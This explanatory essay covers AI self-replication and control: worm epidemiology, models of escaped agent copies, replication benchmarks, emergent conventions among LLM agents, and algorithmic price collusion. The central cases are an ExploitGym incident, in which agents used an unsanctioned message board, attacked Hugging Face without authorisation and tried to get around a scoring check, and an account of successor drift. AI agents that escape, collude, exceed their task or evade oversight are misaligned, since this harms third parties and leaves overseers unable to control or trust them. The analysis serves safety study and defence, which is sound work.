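The population shrinks only if *c* is more than two thirds, so it still grows when defenders remove half of all the copies. The threshold is higher if each copy keeps running after it has made its 3 new ones. If defenders remove the same share of old and new copies, the population changes by a factor of 4(1 − *c*) per generation, and *c* has to exceed three quarters for the population to shrink.

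Defenders can also reduce the number of machines that will accept a copy. If they repair half of them, each copy produces only 1.5 new ones on average, and removing slightly more than a third of the copies is then enough to make the outbreak shrink. Even without any defence, R falls as the program runs out of new machines, so outbreaks eventually level off.

The time between generations matters as much as R. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer, a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, began to spread. The number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. No person could have responded in that time, so only protections already in place could slow it.

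### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first internet worms on 2 November 1988. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was. He intended the worm to spread widely but use so little computing time that nobody would notice it.

Several copies of the worm would have slowed a computer down, so the worm checked whether each machine already had one. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by making a machine falsely report that it had a copy. Morris therefore programmed the worm to copy itself one time in seven even when a machine reported having a copy.

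Morris underestimated how often copies of the worm would check whether a machine was already infected. If the worm had never copied itself to an infected machine, its reproduction number would have fallen to zero once every machine it could reach had a copy. Under the one-in-seven rule, a copy that checked 70 infected machines would start about 10 more copies, which would begin checking too. Morris had expected copies not to accumulate because shutting a computer down killed the worm. But people typically shut these machines down only every week or two, and copies built up much faster. Computers at universities and military sites slowed to a halt or crashed.

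When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent it from returning. The message arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network that carried it.

The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 machines. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, says he was there when people came up with this figure by guessing that about 60,000 computers were connected to the internet and that the worm might have infected 10 per cent of them. The true number could be much lower or higher.

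Morris wrote the rule himself, and nothing in the worm was learned or evolved. He understood what the rule did on any one machine but misjudged its effect on a network full of copies.

### Why a reproduction number below 1 is not enough

If defenders get R below 1, every family of copies eventually dies out. The population as a whole may not, because new copies can keep arriving. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, a single-author preprint, imagines a company that lets a coding agent copy itself to work on large tasks. A few of the copies start making others outside the authorised environment. The number of unauthorised copies then follows this rule:

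number next generation = R × number now + new escapes.

With R = 0.8 and 10 new escapes per generation, the population grows from nothing and settles at 50:

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised copies | 0 | 10 | 18 | 34 | 45 | 49 |

At 50, the existing copies decline by 10 per generation, which the new escapes exactly replace. The general formula for this level is

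escapes per generation / (1 − R).

Halving the escapes would halve the population, and so would reducing R from 0.8 to 0.6.

If the number of escapes keeps growing, so does the unauthorised population. Suppose the company starts with 1,000 authorised copies and increases them by 10 per cent each generation, with one escape per generation for every 100 authorised copies. R is still 0.8. After 50 generations there are about 117,000 authorised copies and 3,900 unauthorised ones, although every escaped family is dying out. If escapes instead fall from 10 per generation to 5, then 3.3, 2.5 and so on, the unauthorised population shrinks towards zero. But the total number of unauthorised copies over all generations still has no upper limit, so any damage that each copy does would keep adding up.

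The developer in this example has more control over escapes than over copies already at large, because the escapes come from its own systems. Cadotte therefore distinguishes controls that prevent a forbidden copy from controls that remove one afterwards.

His second result concerns two lineages, or families of copies, that each supply something the other needs. In his model, a lineage's reproduction number is

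0.75 + 0.75 × *x* / (1 + *x*),

where *x* is the size of the other lineage. If *x* counts thousands of copies, R is 0.75 for a lineage on its own and reaches 1 when its partner has 500 copies. Cadotte calculated what happens over 30 generations:

| Starting population | Total after 30 generations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 of one lineage, none of the other | Fewer than 1 |
| 490 of each | 188 |
| 500 of each | 1,000 |
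| 510 of each | 7,745 |
| 1,000 of each | About 55 million |

An evaluator who tested either lineage alone would correctly find that it dies out, and would also see both die out if they were tested together in small numbers. Controls can also fail in combination. In an example from Cadotte, either of two sets of rules would eliminate a population, but alternating between them makes it double every generation. This can happen if the first set allows copies to spread only from one place to a second, and the second set allows them to spread only back again.

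Selection can also make a population more dangerous when no agent in it changes. Suppose 90 per cent of agents have a 1 per cent chance of making an unauthorised copy at each opportunity, while the other 10 per cent have a 51 per cent chance and leave twice as many descendants. A regulator requires the average to stay below 11 per cent:

| Generation | Share of riskier agents | Average chance of an unauthorised copy |
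|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 18% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 31% | 16.4% |

The population passes inspection at the start but exceeds the limit two generations later. With ten opportunities per generation, Cadotte expects about 22 unauthorised copies over eight generations, compared with 4.8 if both types reproduced equally.

These are proofs and calculations about models, with numbers chosen to show how a guarantee can fail. No developer would knowingly deploy agents that made unauthorised copies half the time, and nobody knows whether real AI lineages would help one another reproduce. The result about continuing escapes is the most secure because it assumes little more than a steady supply of them. Biologists and mathematicians also already use similar models for populations sustained by immigration. The result means that a company cannot show that escapes are under control just by showing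 that it removes escaped copies quickly.

### Tests of AI replication

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's own parameters, getting money or computing power, installing the model on new machines and keeping it running there. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tested these separately, with 20 groups of tasks. In 15 of the groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to 9 groups.

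This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. However, some models avoided tasks or falsely claimed to have done work, so the scores may understate their abilities. *RepliBench* concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly. In results from the third quarter of 2025, models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and staying in place. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in reality, or that it would try to.

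The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts for governments around the world, similarly judged in February 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities to escape human control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

Other researchers have tested the whole process at once. One group reported in 2025 that 11 of 32 AI systems could produce a working, separate copy of themselves when told to. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, reported in May 2026 that success rates had risen within a year from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* describes a University of Toronto experiment in which a worm using a small, free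 model reached an average of 20 of the 33 machines on an isolated network.

These results show that some AI systems can copy themselves under favourable conditions, and that the ability is improving. They don't provide a reproduction number (R) for the real internet, where nobody has arranged suitable targets. Success rates are a poor substitute for R. A program that succeeds once in 100 attempts but makes 300 attempts per generation has an R of 3 before any removals. A program that succeeds 81 per cent of the time still has an R of zero if it finds no machine that can run it.

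### Anthropic's forecast

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported that small open-weight models could carry out many of the steps in copying themselves between cheap household devices, but not the whole process (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). One larger model, GLM-5.2, completed the process, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that it installed a much smaller model instead of copying itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and was far too big for the target machines, so in von Neumann's terms it acted as a constructor working from another machine's description.

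Anthropic expects small models to match this level by the end of 2026 if they improve at their historical rate. It adds that small replicators "may be possible soon after", as quoted in Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. The year-end date therefore applies to performance in a test, and a small model could meet the forecast without any program spreading among real televisions and ovens.

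The deadline has not passed. As of November 2026, no published test appears to have met the forecast or led Anthropic to revise it. That month, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, and the US Homeland Security Secretary suggested that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigations instead pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

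Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a much bolder claim in September, writing that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked machines). Nobody can test this claim before 2027.

Critics objected to both the experiment and the way Anthropic presented it. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", as Geo News (2026) reports. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, noted that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. He said the experiment was set up to succeed and still did not demonstrate the headline claim, according to Nolan.

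Kurtzer is right about the headline, since no small model completed the process. The objection that the test included an instruction to spread is weaker. Because of that instruction, the test is no evidence that a model would decide to replicate, although OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to. But a criminal could give the same instruction, and several of the experts in Live Science consider this the more realistic danger. Whoever released such a program might be no more able to stop it than Morris was.

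The lack of passwords matters more because it removed a step that a real worm would have to complete. Many real devices are also badly protected, but the simplified test gives little basis for forecasting how many of them a model could enter. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Geo News that autonomous spread of AI is neither impossible nor guaranteed, and that its likelihood is unknown.

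### Size and visibility

AI models are enormous compared with ordinary malware. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in testing security by attacking it, said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time a model copied itself to a new machine would be very noticeable. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that he also compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results would be much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring.

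Smaller models avoid part of this problem. A model with 9 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4.5 gigabytes, about as much as a film. Few households monitor their television's network traffic as closely as a company monitors its servers, so O'Reilly's objection is weaker for the devices Anthropic studied.

But small models are less capable and cheap devices are slow. When Anthropic ran a 26-billion-parameter model on TV boxes, it produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 300-token answer would take nearly 13 minutes. According to Tom's Hardware, models small enough to fit on such devices cannot reliably complete the sequence. Anthropic essentially forecasts that such devices will become able to run models that can.

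The program's slow spread would help defenders. Reports of Anthropic's estimate differ: Digital Trends says the number of copies would double in about a day, and Nolan says a few days. Getting from one device to a million takes 20 doublings, or about 60 days if each takes three days. Slammer spread across the internet in minutes. Sixty days would be enough to study the program and distribute repairs, provided somebody noticed it early and device owners installed the repairs. Many owners never update their televisions, and neither Anthropic nor the company that made the model could switch off the copies.

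### The malware record

Malware has been copying itself across computers since the 1980s. A commenter on Boudry's blog calls this a decades-long natural experiment, in which viruses and worms had billions of machines to attack but never came close to taking over the internet or bringing down civilisation. The commenter expects the same of feral AI.

People have not always been able to control programs that copy themselves. In 2008 a worm called Conficker began infecting millions of Windows computers. Defenders cut it off from its makers, who abandoned it, but six years later people still had not removed it from nearly a million machines.

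Malware has also had little opportunity to evolve by itself. People who write malware want programs they can control, since a botnet that doesn't follow commands is useless for stealing money or attacking websites. Most new versions come from people rewriting the code, as in the breeder scenario, so the record is little guide to what would happen if selection acted on programs that could vary usefully without human help.

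Anthropic argues that AI would also differ from earlier malware because it could work out for itself how to use unfamiliar devices. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of methods, and its reproduction number drops when people repair the faults those methods rely on. A program that found new faults would recover, so defenders would have to keep finding and repairing faults at least as fast. AI can help defenders too, as Boudry expects, but repairs protect only the machines that receive them, and attackers can concentrate on the rest.

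*What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the threat as less novel than it seems. A close precedent is Mirai, a worm that used no AI and controlled about 600,000 cameras, routers and other household devices at its peak in 2016. Its operators used them to flood websites with traffic, and an attack with Mirai that October made many well-known sites unreachable for hours. By then one of its creators had published the source code, and other people were making their own versions. The police caught the original creators, who pleaded guilty in 2017, but the arrests did not stop the versions that others had built.

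## Collective behaviour among interacting AI agents

Morris misjudged how copies of his own worm would affect one another. The behaviour of agents that exchange messages can be even harder to predict, because each agent's choices depend on what the others have done.

The naming game is a simple model of collective behaviour. Two agents meet, and each proposes a name for the same thing without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both gain points and tend to use that name again; otherwise, both lose points. Each then meets another agent. The agents earn no points for agreement across the whole group, but the group usually ends up with a single name.

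A simplified version shows why. Suppose there are two names, A and B. In every round, each agent meets three others at random and adopts whichever name most of them used. If a share *x* of the agents use A, the share in the next round is

*x*² × (3 − 2*x*),

which is the chance that at least two of the three use A. If A starts with 51 per cent, its share grows like this:

| Round | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
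|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share using A | 51% | 52% | 55% | 61% | 74% | 92% | 99.9% |

If A had started with 49 per cent, B would have won. No agent prefers either name or has any information about the group as a whole.

### Conventions among language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with groups of 24 agents, all copies of one language model. Each agent picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if its partner picked the same letter and losing 50 if not. Agents could see a record of their last five meetings, but their prompt described a game with one partner and did not mention a group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by the fifteenth round, while the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

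The researchers then offered only two letters, Q and M. An agent with no record of earlier meetings chose them about equally often, but the groups did not:

| Model | First choices for the group's favoured letter | Runs that settled on it | Agents needed to overturn it | Agents needed to overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
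| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The result for Claude could be chance, since 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least this uneven about 8 per cent of the time. The other three results are far too uneven to be chance.

In Llama 3.1, the bias towards M came from how agents reacted to their records of earlier meetings. An agent that had proposed M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85 per cent of cases, while an agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q in only 45 per cent. Testing agents with no record could not have revealed this. Testing them at their second meeting would not have helped either, because their choices then leaned very slightly towards Q, although the groups always settled on M.

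The last two columns of the table come from a test of how firmly a convention holds. Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers made some agents propose the other one every time. The simplified model also has a tipping point. If a fraction *c* of the agents always use B, A's share in the next round is

(1 − *c*) × *x*² × (3 − 2*x*).

When committed agents make up 10 per cent of the group, the share using A falls from 90 to 83 per cent and stays there, but when they make up 12 per cent, A eventually disappears. Above a threshold of one ninth, the only share of A that can persist is zero. Earlier experiments with people suggested a threshold of about 25 per cent. Among the language models it ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter, and Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q abandoned it even without committed agents.

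### The effect of group size

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with four models and eleven pairs of socially sensitive words. To simulate very large groups, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then sampled choices from those probabilities instead of running the model each time.

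Interaction sometimes amplified or reversed a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created a new one. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups settled on "her" for two of the models and "his" for the other two, although single agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Someone who tested this model in groups of four would have predicted the wrong word for a group of 24.

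Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was 2 for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another. The simplified model suggests that this happens because chance differences in the agents' starting choices matter less in larger groups. If each agent starts with a 51 per cent chance of using A, a group of 24 begins with A in the majority about 46 per cent of the time and B about 38 per cent, with a tie in the remaining cases. In a group of 10,000, A begins in the majority about 98 per cent of the time.

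A designer could therefore forecast a large group better than a small one, if someone has measured how the agents respond to one another. The agents may not reach agreement, however. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which language models agreed on an arbitrary choice only in groups below a critical size, and that size differed between models.

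### Whether the conventions are emergent

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether the models organised themselves. They point out that the simulation has a built-in rule favouring a name after a match. They also suspect that the models' training data describes such games and that the models are reproducing the known result. When they described the game to 14 models and asked about it, most identified it as a coordination game and gave the best move after a success, but fewer predicted that the players would converge.

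Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked models whether they were playing against one opponent or a population, and the models always answered one opponent. An agent that applied the textbook advice for two players would stick to its first successful name, so different pairs would get stuck on different names. The advice therefore cannot explain agreement across a group, or why a committed minority can overturn a convention that everyone already shares.

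The reply is persuasive about the collective bias, because knowing that players tend to agree is not enough to predict which letter they will agree on. The lopsided reactions may still come from training data, but that would not help a designer much, because testing one agent would still not reveal the bias.

### Pricing programs that do not compete

When interacting agents set prices, their behaviour can cost people money. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published simulations in which two firms sold similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. Each firm had its own program, which set the firm's price and learned by trial and error to maximise its profit. The programs had access to the previous period's prices but could not communicate with each other, and they were not instructed to cooperate. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, while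 a single owner of both firms would have charged about 1.92.

The economists measured where profits ended up between these two cases:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

"Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (Calvano et al., 2020) simulated markets in which learning programs set each firm's prices. With two firms, the programs earned about 85 per cent of the extra profit that full collusion would bring over competition. The share was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. When the researchers forced one of two programs to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its own, and both returned to the high price over the next few periods. The economists concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels hold together.

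Other economists suspect that the programs stopped experimenting before they discovered that undercutting is profitable. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices fell close to the competitive level when programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. The high prices therefore depend on how the programs learn, though the punishments may still have been real. Better software should solve the problem if poor learning causes the high prices, but might make it worse if punishment does.

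The firms in this example have not lost control, because they got the higher profits they wanted. The outcome is a problem for customers and regulators. Competition law usually applies to agreements between firms, and these firms made no agreement.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents coordinated without being instructed to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software faults, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents accessed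 systems without authorisation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main participant was an internal research model similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within a few hours of the first message on the board, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. Agents then divided up the work. While one coordinator was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined in.

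Conventions also formed, much as in the naming game. One agent created a mailbox for replies and announced it, but no other agent used it. Five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time a few others responded. Later agents copied the pattern, and one of the copies grew to 124 entries. Agents also used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with one another's work, though this did not always succeed. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived.

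Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, although the group never found a general way to fool the test's scoring software.

METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but they joined because they expected it to help the group. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to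 get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

METR's investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions.

### Emergence or a faulty test

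OpenAI's report describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. The evidence for the role of impossible tasks is strong. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

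Calling the behaviour "rare" is less convincing, because it had already appeared in training. OpenAI had trained its models to work together using an official tool, and it believes they generalised from this to unapproved channels. In May, an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file, and other agents found the note and began leaving their own. OpenAI later discovered that training had sometimes rewarded unauthorised communication and cheating. In one of the training runs for the research model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

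Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI also missed several chances to intervene. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents using an improvised message board, but saw no need to stop the test. A more serious alert in early July led OpenAI to take the affected system offline and repair it. Incident managers did not realise how significant the messages were, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI detected the new activity on 19 July, after the attack had ended, and later paused some of its training.

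The faulty test and the training explain why agents sought help, and why they sought it from one another, but not the mailboxes, division of labour or vetoes, which OpenAI had not designed. The group organised itself, but much of what it did was not emergent by De Wolf and Holvoet's definition, because some agents had explicit plans for the whole group. OpenAI's monitoring could in principle have caught these plans, since the agents wrote them in their messages and reasoning.

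Removing impossible tasks would probably have prevented most of this activity, but it would not work in general. ExploitGym's developers did not know which tasks were impossible, and customers also ask agents to do impossible things.

### The caution from Moltbook

Coordination among agents can also look more spontaneous than it is. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon became famous for posts in which agents appeared to found a religion or discuss how to avoid human attention. But each agent had an owner who could tell it what to write. The security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site did not check whether an account belonged to an AI or to a person running a script.

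A strange post on a site like Moltbook is weak evidence about what agents do by themselves. To attribute the post to the agent, a researcher would need the agent's instructions and a record of what it had read beforehand. Flint Ashery and colleagues wrote all the prompts in their experiment, so they knew that nobody had asked the agents to settle on a common letter. METR could trace nearly any message on the OpenAI board to the agent that wrote it and read that agent's reasoning. Moltbook's readers had no such records. Some of its agents may well have influenced one another, but readers cannot tell how much from the posts alone.

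### Testing and influencing groups

Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this cannot establish the safety of a group. It distinguishes three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals come into conflict, and agents that people want to compete cooperate instead (collusion). Conflict can arise even when each agent does exactly what its owner wants, because the owners want different things.

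Errors that would be acceptable in one agent can add up when a message passes through many agents, just as they do over the steps of a long task. Voting is a common safeguard, but it works only if the agents make different mistakes. If three agents each err 10 per cent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases. If they are copies of one model that all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, as often as a single agent.

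Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend testing models together in simulations that allow unexpected behaviour to develop, and checking how well the results match real use. The naming game suggests these tests should include groups of different sizes and agents with different histories. No test can cover every combination of agents that might meet on the internet, so people also need ways to influence a group while it is running.

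One way to control how ideas spread among agents is to limit which agents can communicate. Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 possible pairs, but if they can talk only within teams of six, there are 3,000. An idea that starts in one team then has no direct route to the others. However, the agents lose some of the benefits of working together, such as the improvement in accuracy when two models debate a question. The limit also works only if agents stay within it, and OpenAI's agents made contact even though they were not supposed to have any.

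Reliable identities would let people trace an action to an agent and its owner, which they could not do on Moltbook. But reliable identities can also help a group that is doing something wrong. Near the end of the Hugging Face incident, agents worried about impersonation began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this purpose. The signatures made it safer for agents to follow each other's orders, regardless of what the orders were.

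Designers can also change what agents gain from one another's behaviour. Hammond and colleagues suggest adapting methods in which agents reward their peers for cooperating. These might reduce conflict, but regulators do not want pricing programs to cooperate more. Rewarding individual success may not prevent unwanted cooperation, since some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group. Their training had rewarded collaboration, so a developer who wants to prevent this would have to change what training rewards.

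A designer can place a few agents with fixed behaviour in the group. One such agent among 48 was enough to move the Llama 3 groups from their less favoured letter to the other, even though the remaining 47 were not modified. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the same method.

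## AI systems that build their successors

An agent planted in a group influences the others by what it says to them. An AI system can have more direct influence over its successors, which are the later systems it designs, trains or modifies. If those successors build successors of their own, the original designer's intent has to carry over at each step.

*Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Good, a British statistician, thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. His better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines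 is one of these activities, Good argued that such a machine could design better ones, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He declined to guess what design principles the later machines would use.

### When improvement accelerates

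Good's conclusion depends on a condition that he did not state. A machine may be able to design a better one and still take longer over each improvement than over the last, because the easy improvements come first. A simple growth equation includes both effects:

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*<sup>*e*</sup>,

where *A* is the current level of the technology and *k* is a constant. The exponent *e* is an elasticity, which means that raising *A* by 1 per cent raises the rate of improvement by about *e* per cent. It is high if better systems do research much faster, and low if the remaining problems are much harder. Each doubling of *A* takes 2<sup>1−*e*</sup> times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the later ones take this many:

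| *e* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 | 272 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 0.5 |

Every system in the table builds a better one, but growth slows in the first row, is exponential in the second and accelerates only in the third. In the third row, the doubling time shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. No real technology could do that, so *e* would have to fall at some point, though perhaps only after a great deal had changed.

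Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this reasoning to AI and conclude that an explosion need not follow even if AI can do all the research. In their model, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computation to reach a given capability. By one measure it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. It affects further progress in two ways:

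*e* = (effect of efficiency on research) + (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on research).

The first term reflects how hard it is to find new ideas. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more researchers. The second term represents the loop that Good had in mind. Suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8 per cent. Then *e* is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress slows unless people add more researchers or computers. If the same gain in capability sped up research by 1.4 per cent instead, *e* would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate by itself.

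These effects can also shrink along the way. If an AI proposes ten times as many experiments, the laboratory gains little unless it has enough computers to run more of them. Shortages of data, or of people with the judgement to choose good projects, could have the same result. AI might also get much better at AI research without improving as much at other work.

Nobody has measured the returns on using AI to improve AI well enough to know whether progress would accelerate. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed but says the returns to software research could plausibly be high enough for faster-than-exponential growth.

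### Carrying intent by proof

Faster improvement leaves less time for people to correct each successor, so it would help if the systems themselves could guarantee that every change was a good one. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program of this kind, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It works roughly as follows:

1. The designer writes a starting program, a utility function that measures success, and axioms that describe the hardware, the program and what is known of the environment.
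2. While the program works on its tasks, another part of it searches through possible proofs.
3. The search looks for a proof that making a particular change now would lead to higher expected utility than continuing to search.
4. If it finds one, the machine makes the change. The change may affect any part of the software, including the proof search.

Because step 3 compares each change with waiting for a better one, the machine does not accept a small improvement that would block a larger one, as far as it can prove from its axioms. It may miss real improvements that it cannot prove. It also protects only the utility function that somebody wrote down, so a Gödel machine in charge of Wiener's bottle factory would go on making bottles more efficiently through every rewrite.

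A further difficulty arises when the machine builds a successor that will also act only on proofs. The parent cannot examine all the successor's future actions, so it needs a general argument:

1. The successor acts only when it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore whatever the successor does is safe.

If the successor uses the same axioms as the parent, the parent can establish the second step only by proving that its own proofs are reliable. That would also prove that its axioms are consistent, meaning that they can never be used to prove a falsehood such as 1 = 2. Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this problem the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

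A machine can still approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. Suppose level 0 is a basic set of axioms and each higher level adds the assumption that proofs at the level below are reliable. A machine at level 10 can approve a successor at level 9, which can approve one at level 8, and so on, but the chain ends at level 0, after ten successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this obstacle, though they considered the puzzle only partly solved. They also left open how a machine that reasons with probabilities should judge its successors.

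The obstacle is a limit on proof, but people trust many things without proof. Mathematicians, for example, rely on one another's theorems even though they cannot prove from their own axioms that those axioms are consistent. A more serious practical problem is that nobody can state the relevant facts about a large neural network, let alone prove them. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, adds that engineers cannot modify such a network part by part, and that training it on something new tends to destroy what it learned before unless they mix in old examples. Language models keep much of their earlier learning through several stages of training, so Erden's claim that current methods are completely incapable of integrating new knowledge is too strong for them. But they can still lose some of that learning, so a successor can lose a safeguard that nobody intended to change.

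### Drift across generations

Without proofs, developers rely on tests, and tests miss things. Suppose each successor preserves 99 per cent of the intended behaviour that its predecessor still had, and nothing restores the rest. After 50 generations the share left is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61 per cent. The result is very different if people also repair part of the total departure from the original intent in each generation:

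| Generation | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| A tenth of the departure repaired | 99% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Half of the departure repaired | 99.5% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Even weak correction stops the decline, because the further systems drift from the original intent, the more errors are repaired, until repairs balance new errors. This works only if people compare each successor with the original intent. If they compare it only with its predecessor and accept 99 per cent agreement, they could approve all 50 generations and end up with a system that agrees with the original intent only 61 per cent. A predecessor that has already drifted is also poorly suited to writing tests for the next system, and it can pass on unwanted traits through training data that looks harmless.

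The calculation gives all departures equal weight, although losing 1 per cent of a model's politeness matters less than losing the 1 per cent of its behaviour that lets people switch it off.

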